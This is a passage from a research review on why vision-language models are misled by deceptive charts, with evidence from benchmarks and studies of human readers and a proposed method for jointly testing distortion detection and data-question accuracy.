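Some results on charts suggest that models go wrong at a later step, when they have the relevant information but don't use it. InternVL2.5 correctly listed the axes of 25 misleading charts, but still answered 18 of the questions wrongly with that list in its prompt. Consistent with this explanation, warnings that named the distortion also did little to help the three small models that Tonglet and colleagues tested. However, those models had to answer without writing out any reasoning.

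Models that find a distortion seem to use that information more often than not. In the sample that Chen and colleagues examined, models answered two thirds of the questions correctly after marking and explaining the right part of the chart. They may have got some of the remaining third wrong because they didn't use what they had found, or because they misread values.

### The model may misread the values

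A model that correctly identifies where the axis starts still has to read the bars. *ChartProbe* (Khoshnoodi and Bargal, 2026) tests chart-reading skills separately, using questions generated from the code behind ordinary charts. Perception questions cover what is visible without reading any values, such as which bar is taller. Grounding questions require matching a label to a bar or giving a named bar's value. Simple reasoning questions require one calculation, such as the difference between two bars. On bar charts, InternVL3.5-8B scored 36.8% for perception, 52.1% for grounding and 53.5% for simple reasoning.

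Khoshnoodi and Bargal then trained models on these simpler skills without showing them any complex questions. Nearly every version of the training improved their answers to complex ones. Training Qwen3.5-9B on perception and grounding raised its score for simple calculations on pie charts from 11.8% to 64.9%, about the same as training it directly on the calculations (63.5%). An error that looks like poor reasoning may therefore begin with a failure to read the chart.

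Part of the improvement may have come from learning the expected answer format. For complex questions, Khoshnoodi and Bargal scored answers by how closely their text matched the correct ones, so a model could raise its score by replacing a correct sentence with a single word. They also didn't test misleading charts, so their results show that misreading is common but not how much it contributes to misled answers.

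If models get misleading charts wrong because they misread values, they should make similar errors on clean charts, and their wrong answers should vary. The models that Tonglet and colleagues tested on CHARTOM answered about half of the clean questions wrongly, which is consistent with the first prediction. But misreading is a poor explanation for the results on charts with reversed axes and scales in Misleading ChartQA, where 67% of answers matched the misleading reading and only 9% were wrong in another way. Random mistakes in reading values would rarely produce that pattern.

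A distortion can also cause the misreading. Flash noted the break in the axis of one bar chart but still misread Russia's value because it failed to work out how the break affected the scale. The error therefore comes partly from the deception and partly from ordinary chart reading.

### The model may be suspicious of every chart

A model that calls nearly every chart misleading will catch nearly every misleading chart, whether or not it notices the distortion. Gemma 3 is the clearest example, having flagged 99% of the clean tweets in Blasilli and Angelini's test. If such a model then answered a data question wrongly, the error would not conflict with its detection score, because that score is not evidence that it found the distortion.

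General suspicion is a less convincing explanation when a model names a specific fault. According to Lalai and colleagues, GPT-5 reported a truncated axis in 62% of cases that had one and in 5% of clean chart-caption pairs, a ratio of about 12 to 1. For unclear encoding, the rates were 83% and 43%, or about 2 to 1. A report of a truncated axis from GPT-5 is therefore fairly good evidence that it found one, while a report of unclear encoding is weak evidence of a problem with the chart.

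This explanation also can't account for the clearest individual cases, in which models made accurate observations about particular charts. Flash correctly stated which way the axis on its chart ran, and Claude Opus 4.7 wrote that the labels on the water-supply chart contradicted the bar heights before it selected the wrong source.

### How large a difference looks and how large it is

Some wrong answers may come from questions with two reasonable meanings. "How different are the two bars?" could refer to the values or to the visual impression. Research on people shows that a reader's visual impression of the difference can differ from the values that same reader takes from the chart.

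Correll, Bertini and Franconeri (2019), in *Truncating the Y-Axis*, ran three online experiments with charts whose vertical axes started at 0%, 25% or 50% and ended at 100%. A difference of 25 percentage points fills a quarter of the chart's height when the axis starts at 0% and half when it starts at 50%. Participants rated, from 1 to 5, how different the values were or how quickly they were changing.

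In the first experiment, 40 people each rated 48 charts. The ratings rose as the axis started higher. Moving the start of the axis from 0 to 25% raised the average rating by 0.36 points. Results were similar for line charts and bar charts, although many guidelines describe truncation as more harmful in bar charts.

In the third experiment, 25 people typed in the values of the first and last bars before giving each rating. They answered this data question reasonably well, and truncation didn't lead them to overestimate the difference between the values, but their ratings of how large the difference was still rose with truncation.

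Correll and colleagues point out that no rating is correct for every kind of data. A small change in a share price can mean an enormous gain or loss, and an axis that starts at zero might hide the change. A high rating for a truncated chart is therefore an error only if the question makes clear what counts as a large difference.

VisDeception's question about truncated axes only partly makes clear whether the model should judge the data or how the chart looks. It asks the model to "rate the difference in values", and the answer options give percentages. But Mahbub and colleagues say the question requires reasoning about the perceived visual difference, even though they calculate the correct answer from the data. A model that followed their description could therefore get the answer wrong. The shift in Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers on truncated axes nearly disappeared after they changed the answer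 options. This fits the explanation that the question was ambiguous, although they had also added new chart types.

Ambiguity in the question can't explain most of the more serious errors. No reasonable reading of a question about GDP turns a rise into a fall, and the agents that had to find the largest source of water had no reason to think the task was about the tallest bar. Ambiguity is most plausible as an explanation for ratings of size on truncated charts, and it should have little effect when the question asks for a percentage.

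### People who know about the distortion

Warnings don't fully protect people either. *Truncating Bar Graphs Persistently Misleads Viewers* (Yang, Vargas Restrepo and colleagues, 2021) reports five studies in which people judged differences between bars to be larger when the axis was truncated. Explaining truncation just before participants rated the charts reduced this effect but did not remove it.

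Across the five studies, 83.5% of participants showed the effect. If that means only that someone's average rating was higher for truncated charts, about half of the participants would have qualified by chance, so the figure is less striking than it sounds. Yang and colleagues found that graph literacy did not predict how strongly a person was affected. PhD students in quantitative fields were slightly more resistant than those in the humanities, but only when neither group had received a warning.

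Making the truncation visible on the chart helped little. In their second experiment, Correll and colleagues recruited 32 people and compared ordinary truncated bars with two other designs, one with a gap in the axis and bars and one with bars that faded out at the bottom. Neither design significantly reduced the ratings, though the overall difference between the designs was borderline significant (p = 0.05), so a small effect is possible. 78% of participants correctly answered a separate question about truncation, so most understood it in principle.

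Some people notice an unusual axis without seeing why it matters. In *Debunking misleading graphs effectively* (2026), many vocationally educated young adults noted that an axis did not start at zero but drew no conclusion from this. One observed only that it ran from 250 to 550 in steps of 50. Only a few recognised that the bars exaggerated the difference between the values. The researchers coded these as two levels of recognition, a distinction that would also be useful for models. Flash's output identified an inverted axis, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's output also explained what the inversion meant for the slope of the line, and only Pro answered correctly.

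Replacing the chart may work better than explaining its fault. In *Debunking strategies for misleading bar charts*, Wijnker, Smeets and colleagues tested four ways to correct charts with manipulated vertical axes. All four helped, and showing people an accurate version of the chart helped most. Similarly, Tonglet and colleagues tested three small VLMs and found that redrawn charts significantly improved the answers of two, while warnings did not significantly improve the answers of any.

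The effect of truncation on people may depend on the setting. Driessen, Vos and colleagues ran a randomised trial in which people saw normal or truncated line charts in two contexts. They concluded that the charts were "less misleading than expected", a phrase from the title of their paper, *Misleading graphs in context*.

The parallel suggests that knowing about a distortion and answering without its influence are separate abilities, and that researchers should test both. People and VLMs may still fail for different reasons. Most of the human studies measured impressions of size, and in the third experiment by Correll and colleagues, people got the difference between the values about right. But the most serious VLM errors are wrong statements about the data, such as a reversed trend. People and models also struggle with different charts. For example, students did very well on CHARTOM's pictorial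 bars, but the models did very badly on that type of distortion.

People and VLMs could behave similarly for different reasons. A person may keep a strong impression of the bar heights after learning the true values. A VLM may have learned to associate a falling line with the word "decrease", or to imitate the mistakes in people's descriptions of charts. These are conjectures, and none of the studies of warned readers tested them.

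### Several explanations at once

The most likely explanation depends on the distortion. With inverted axes, many models probably don't notice the inversion, since they rarely mention it and often miss it even when given a definition. But Flash's answer shows that noticing the inversion isn't always enough to correct the answer. When Qwen3-VL-32B had to describe each chart first, the error added by inverted axes fell by about half. The rest could come from inversions it missed or from ones it recorded and then ignored.

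Misread values are a less likely cause of wrong answers when a chart has a truncated axis. InternVL2.5 extracted correct tables from 81% of such charts, so it could usually read the numbers. A model that can read the values may still give an exaggerated answer because it does not check the axis, does not use the information it has, or is asked an ambiguous question.

Misreading is much more plausible for 3D effects and dual axes. Recognising that a pie chart is drawn in 3D doesn't reveal the true size of its slices, and recognising that a chart has two vertical axes doesn't show which line belongs to which axis. A warning that names these distortions would still leave the hardest part of the data question unsolved.

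A model may recognise cherry-picking and still be unable to give the right answer, because the chart doesn't contain the necessary data. For example, someone shown COVID-19 cases for only the summers of 2020 and 2021 can't calculate how far cases fell in the spring between them. The best answer to a question about the vaccination campaign would be that the chart doesn't show enough to judge it. A benchmark has to accept that answer to give the model credit for recognising the omission.

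## How to test both abilities on the same charts

A joint test would directly measure how often a model finds a distortion and still answers wrongly. The tester asks the same model a detection question and a data question about every chart, then records whether it flagged the chart as misleading and whether it gave the misled answer. Chen and colleagues came closest to measuring this, but they did not report how many charts their figure covers. CHARTOM also includes two questions about each chart, but one of them is about how people will answer.

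### Crossing the two outcomes

In an invented example, a model sees 100 misleading charts, flags 80 of them and gives the misled answer on 45. The 20 charts it didn't flag can account for at most 20 of the misled answers. The other 25 or more must concern charts that it did flag:

80 + 45 − 100 = 25

In general, if a model flags *F* of *N* misleading charts and gives the misled answer on *M* of them, the number *B* that fall into both groups has these limits:

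max(0, *F* + *M* − *N*) ≤ *B* ≤ min(*F*, *M*)

The share of flagged charts that still mislead the model is *B* / *F*. The totals in the example allow *B* to be anywhere from 25 to 45, and a model with 25 would behave very differently from one with 45.

| | Smallest overlap | Largest overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged and misled | 25 | 45 |
| Flagged, not misled | 55 | 35 |
| Not flagged, misled | 20 | 0 |
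| Not flagged, not misled | 0 | 20 |
| Share of flagged charts that still mislead | 31% | 56% |
| Share of unflagged charts that mislead | 100% | 0% |

When the overlap between flagged charts and wrong answers is smallest, every chart the model failed to flag misled it, so better detection might prevent some errors. When the overlap is largest, the model had already flagged every chart that misled it, so flagging more would not prevent any errors. Telling these models apart requires counting the charts that each one both flagged and answered wrongly.

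The lower limit is often zero. If the model flagged 60 charts and gave the misled answer on 35, the two groups might not overlap. The limits apply only when both counts come from the same model and the same charts. If the 80 flags came from a set of truncated axes and the 45 misled answers from a set of inverted ones, no chart would be in both groups, and the sum could not be used to calculate an overlap.

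### What the flags are worth

Suppose the tester adds clean versions of the 100 charts and the model flags 60 of them. Of its 140 flags, 80 are on misleading charts, so a flag raises the probability that a chart is misleading from 50% to only 57%. If one chart in ten were misleading, as might happen in ordinary use, a flag would raise it from 10% to about 13%.

The false alarms also weaken the conclusion about the 25 charts. Suppose the model flags every chart whose distortion it recognises, and flags 60% of the rest, the same rate as for clean charts. It would then reach 80 flags by recognising 50 distortions and flagging 30 of the other 50 charts. The lower limit on the overlap between recognised distortions and misled answers would be 50 + 45 − 100 = −5, so all 45 misled answers could be on charts whose distortion the model didn't recognise.

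This calculation is crude, because a model may be more prone to false alarms on some charts than on others. A better approach is to count a flag only if the model names the right distortion, and to check that it doesn't report the same distortion on the clean version.

### Why subtracting the accuracies fails

It might seem simpler to subtract a model's accuracy on data questions from its accuracy on detection questions. But a model that guesses will get 50% on a yes/no detection question, if half the charts are misleading, and about 14% on a data question with seven options. A standard correction rescales accuracy so that guessing scores 0 and a perfect model scores 1:

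corrected score = (accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance)

A model with 80% accuracy on the yes/no question and 66% on the seven-option question scores about 0.6 on both after correcting for chance. The 14-point difference in accuracy comes entirely from the number of options.

Subtraction is still invalid with the corrected scores, because the correction assumes that a model without the right answer picks an option at random, while a misled model picks a particular wrong one. If it did so on every chart, its accuracy would be zero and its corrected score about −0.17. Even with a perfect correction, the overlap couldn't be determined from two averages, as in the table.

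### Running the test

The two questions belong in separate sessions, because asking whether a chart is misleading warns the model that it might be. If that question comes first, the model answers the data question after the warning, and perhaps with its own description of the distortion in front of it. Asking the data question first avoids this but may affect the verdict, since a model that has just reported a difference of 150% might be less likely to call the chart misleading. Even a later task in the same prompt may influence a verdict. In the test by Blasilli and Angelini, the models' average MCC was slightly higher when the next task was to look for intentions than when it was to look for rhetoric, and the difference was statistically significant. Seto and colleagues gave each question in their chart-reading test its own session, because the answer options for one question might influence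 the answer to another.

A third session, with the detection question followed by the data question, would help explain the errors. On the chart with bars of 100 and 115 and an axis that starts at 90, a model that answers "150%" in the data session but "15%" after the detection question probably didn't check the axis the first time. If it names the truncated axis and still answers "150%", it noticed the truncation but failed to correct for it.

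Separate sessions can show that a model can find a distortion, but not that it noticed the distortion while answering the data question. To test this, the tester needs free-text answers, scored once for the conclusion and once for any caveat the model adds without being asked. "The right-hand value is 150% higher, although the axis starts at 90" has a wrong conclusion and a correct caveat, which is direct evidence that the model noticed the axis but was still misled. "It is 15% higher" is correct but doesn't show whether the model noticed the axis. Caveats about clean charts need scoring too, since a model that adds a warning to every answer has not detected anything. Free text takes more judgement to score than multiple-choice answers, so at least two people should score a sample and report how often they agree.

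Multiple-choice questions can hide what a reader noticed. Ge, Cui and Kay (2023) developed the *CALVI* test with 497 people. In one pie chart, the slice for a phone brand is labelled 40% but drawn larger than half the pie. The question is whether the brand has more than half the market. Of the 124 people who explained their answers, 86 went by the label and said no, 22 went by the slice and said yes, and 16 said the answer could not be inferred. Ge and colleagues accept only the last answer and attribute the other two to the distortion. Yet in the water-supply task that Li and colleagues gave to web agents, trusting the printed labels over the bars was the correct choice. A free-text answer could give the labelled value and point out the contradiction, and a scorer could credit each part separately.

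Every misleading chart also needs a clean version, both to check whether the model can answer the data question without the misleading design and to measure false alarms. The Deception Score and paired robust accuracy both use such pairs, but they cover only answers and actions. In a joint test, the tester could report the table twice, once for all the charts and once for those whose clean version the model read correctly. The second table would leave out most of the charts the model couldn't read anyway.

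If the options include "cannot be inferred", some questions about clean charts should offer it as a wrong answer. *Adaptive Assessment of Visualization Literacy* (2023) describes a shorter version of CALVI and reports that this option is very likely to be correct whenever it appears in a question about a misleading chart. To stop people from always choosing it, the shorter test includes four questions about clean charts where it is wrong. Without such questions, a VLM that treats every chart as misleading would appear to read charts carefully.

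### Choosing questions that the distortion affects

Ge and colleagues argue that a chart can be misleading only in relation to a particular question, and a review, *Characterizing Data Visualization Literacy* (2025), repeats the point. On a line chart with an inverted axis, someone who overlooks the inversion will get the trend wrong but can still read the value for a given year from the tick labels. A model that flags the inversion and reads that value correctly hasn't shown that it can use what it detected, because reading the value doesn't depend on noticing the inversion. Results should therefore be reported separately for each distortion and each kind of data question.

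Ge and colleagues also devised a way to check whether a question measures what it should. They divide the share of wrong answers that are misled answers by the share expected if people picked wrong answers at random. With four options and one misled answer, the expected share is a third. If 60% of the wrong answers are the misled one, the ratio is 0.6 / 0.33, or 1.8. A ratio near 1 suggests that people get the question wrong for reasons other than being misled. The check doesn't work for questions like the one about the phone brand, where every wrong option counts as a misled answer, because the ratio is then always 1.

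Breaking down the results takes many charts. If 25 of 80 flagged charts mislead a model, a rough 95% confidence interval for the share runs from 21% to 41%. Splitting 100 charts across eight distortions would leave only about a dozen for each, far too few for a useful estimate. VisDeception has 100 pairs per distortion, which is more suitable. Each question also needs several runs, since a model may flag a chart in one run and accept it in the next.

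Much of the material for a joint test already exists. Seto and colleagues corrected 285 charts, and they could fill in most of the table by asking the three models they tested Misleading ChartQA's data questions about both versions of each chart. They would first have to check the answers for the corrected charts, because removing a distortion can change which option is right. They would also have to remove the list of possible distortions from the detection prompt.

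### When data questions are reported as detection

Some papers describe scores on data questions as if they measured detection. Pandey and Ottley (2025), in *Benchmarking Visual Language Models on Standardized Visualization Literacy Tests*, gave CALVI's 45 questions about misleading charts to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.2 Vision. Gemini had the highest accuracy (30.0%) and Claude the lowest (21.8%). The abstract presents Gemini's score as the best result at "identifying misleading visualization elements".

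CALVI's questions are about the data. In one, a chart shows the price of a water bottle in two shops on an axis from $34 to $40, and the task is to give the price in shop A as a proportion of the price in shop B. The options are 17%, 25%, 50% and 90%. Since both prices fall within the axis range, the cheaper bottle costs at least 85% as much as the other, so only 90% can be right. A model could work this out from the tick labels without judging whether the axis is misleading, or it could recognise the truncation and still misjudge the proportion.

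Pandey and Ottley argue that asking directly about misleading elements is unlike most real situations, and that CALVI allows a more natural test because its options include one for questions that the chart can't answer. Some of its questions come close to testing detection. One map shows the number of confirmed cases in three regions, and the question is which region had the most cases per 1,000 people. Answering correctly means noticing that the map doesn't account for population. But for many other questions, including the one about water bottles, a correct answer doesn't show that the model recognised a fault.

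The 30.0% is also close to what guessing would give. The 11 sample questions that Ge and colleagues publish have three or four options each, so random answers to them would average about 30%, though the figure for the full set may differ somewhat. Pandey and Ottley correct for guessing on an ordinary chart-reading test, where Claude's average of 36 correct answers out of 53 falls to about 29, but they report no such correction for CALVI. The models may often have chosen the misled answers, or they may have had trouble reading the charts at all. Pandey and Ottley left out CALVI's 15 questions about sound charts, most of which are versions of the misleading charts with the distortion removed. Those questions would have helped to separate these explanations.

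Their results for individual distortions need similar care. They report that three of the four models detected missing normalisation (a failure to adjust for population, as on the map of cases) with 100% accuracy, and that none of the four ever identified missing data. CALVI has only one question on each of these faults, and each model answered it ten times. The scores therefore show how consistently the models answered two questions, but are weak evidence of how well they detect these faults in general.

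Pandey and Ottley contrast their low scores with the better results that Lo and Qu obtained by asking models directly about misleading elements, and suggest that the framing of the task has a large effect. The contrast can't show this, though it may well be true, because the two studies also used different charts, scoring and, in part, models.

Later papers can repeat such descriptions. Blasilli and Angelini cite the 30% as evidence of poor performance in "spotting misleading visualizations". They also say that the methods Tonglet and colleagues tested, which extract a table or redraw the chart, improve accuracy in detecting misleading charts by up to about 20%, but those gains were in answers to data questions. Someone who relied on the summary might add table extraction to a chart-checking tool without evidence that it would help. It could remove the distortion that the tool is meant to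 find.

Readers can sort out such confusions only if the papers include their prompts. At three 2025 conferences, 23 full papers used language models for visualisation tasks or for answering questions about charts, misleading or not. Seto and colleagues reviewed these papers and found that 12 omitted their prompts. The share ranged from nine of ten papers at IEEE VIS to one of ten at EMNLP, a conference on language processing. Ten of the 12 described the prompt without giving its wording, and the other two gave only illustrative examples.

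A description of a prompt may not show whether it contained a cue, and researchers may disagree about what counts as one. Seto and colleagues call their prompting neutral, although they explain that it names and defines the distortions. A paper on a joint test should therefore include the full text of both prompts, the answer options and any example answers.

### Which score supports which use

A newsroom that wants a tool to check charts before publication needs a detection score. The score should account for false alarms on clean charts and show how often the tool identifies the right distortion, because an editor has to know what to fix. It should also reflect how rare misleading charts are in the newsroom's own work. The tool's accuracy on data questions matters much less, since the editor already has the data.

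Developers of an assistant that explains charts to the public need a paired data-question score from prompts without any cue, because people who ask how much two values differ usually have no reason to warn the assistant about the axis. A high detection score is no substitute, since the model in the invented example flagged 80 misleading charts and still gave the misled answer on 45. Developers who want to add a detection step also need the joint table, because the step can help only with charts that the detector finds and the assistant would otherwise get wrong.

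An agent that places orders or files reports should be scored on the share of tasks in which it takes the right action, since it could answer a question about the chart correctly and still select the wrong option on the form. The test should include clean charts because an agent could avoid many mistakes on misleading ones by asking for a review every time, which would leave its user with most of the work.
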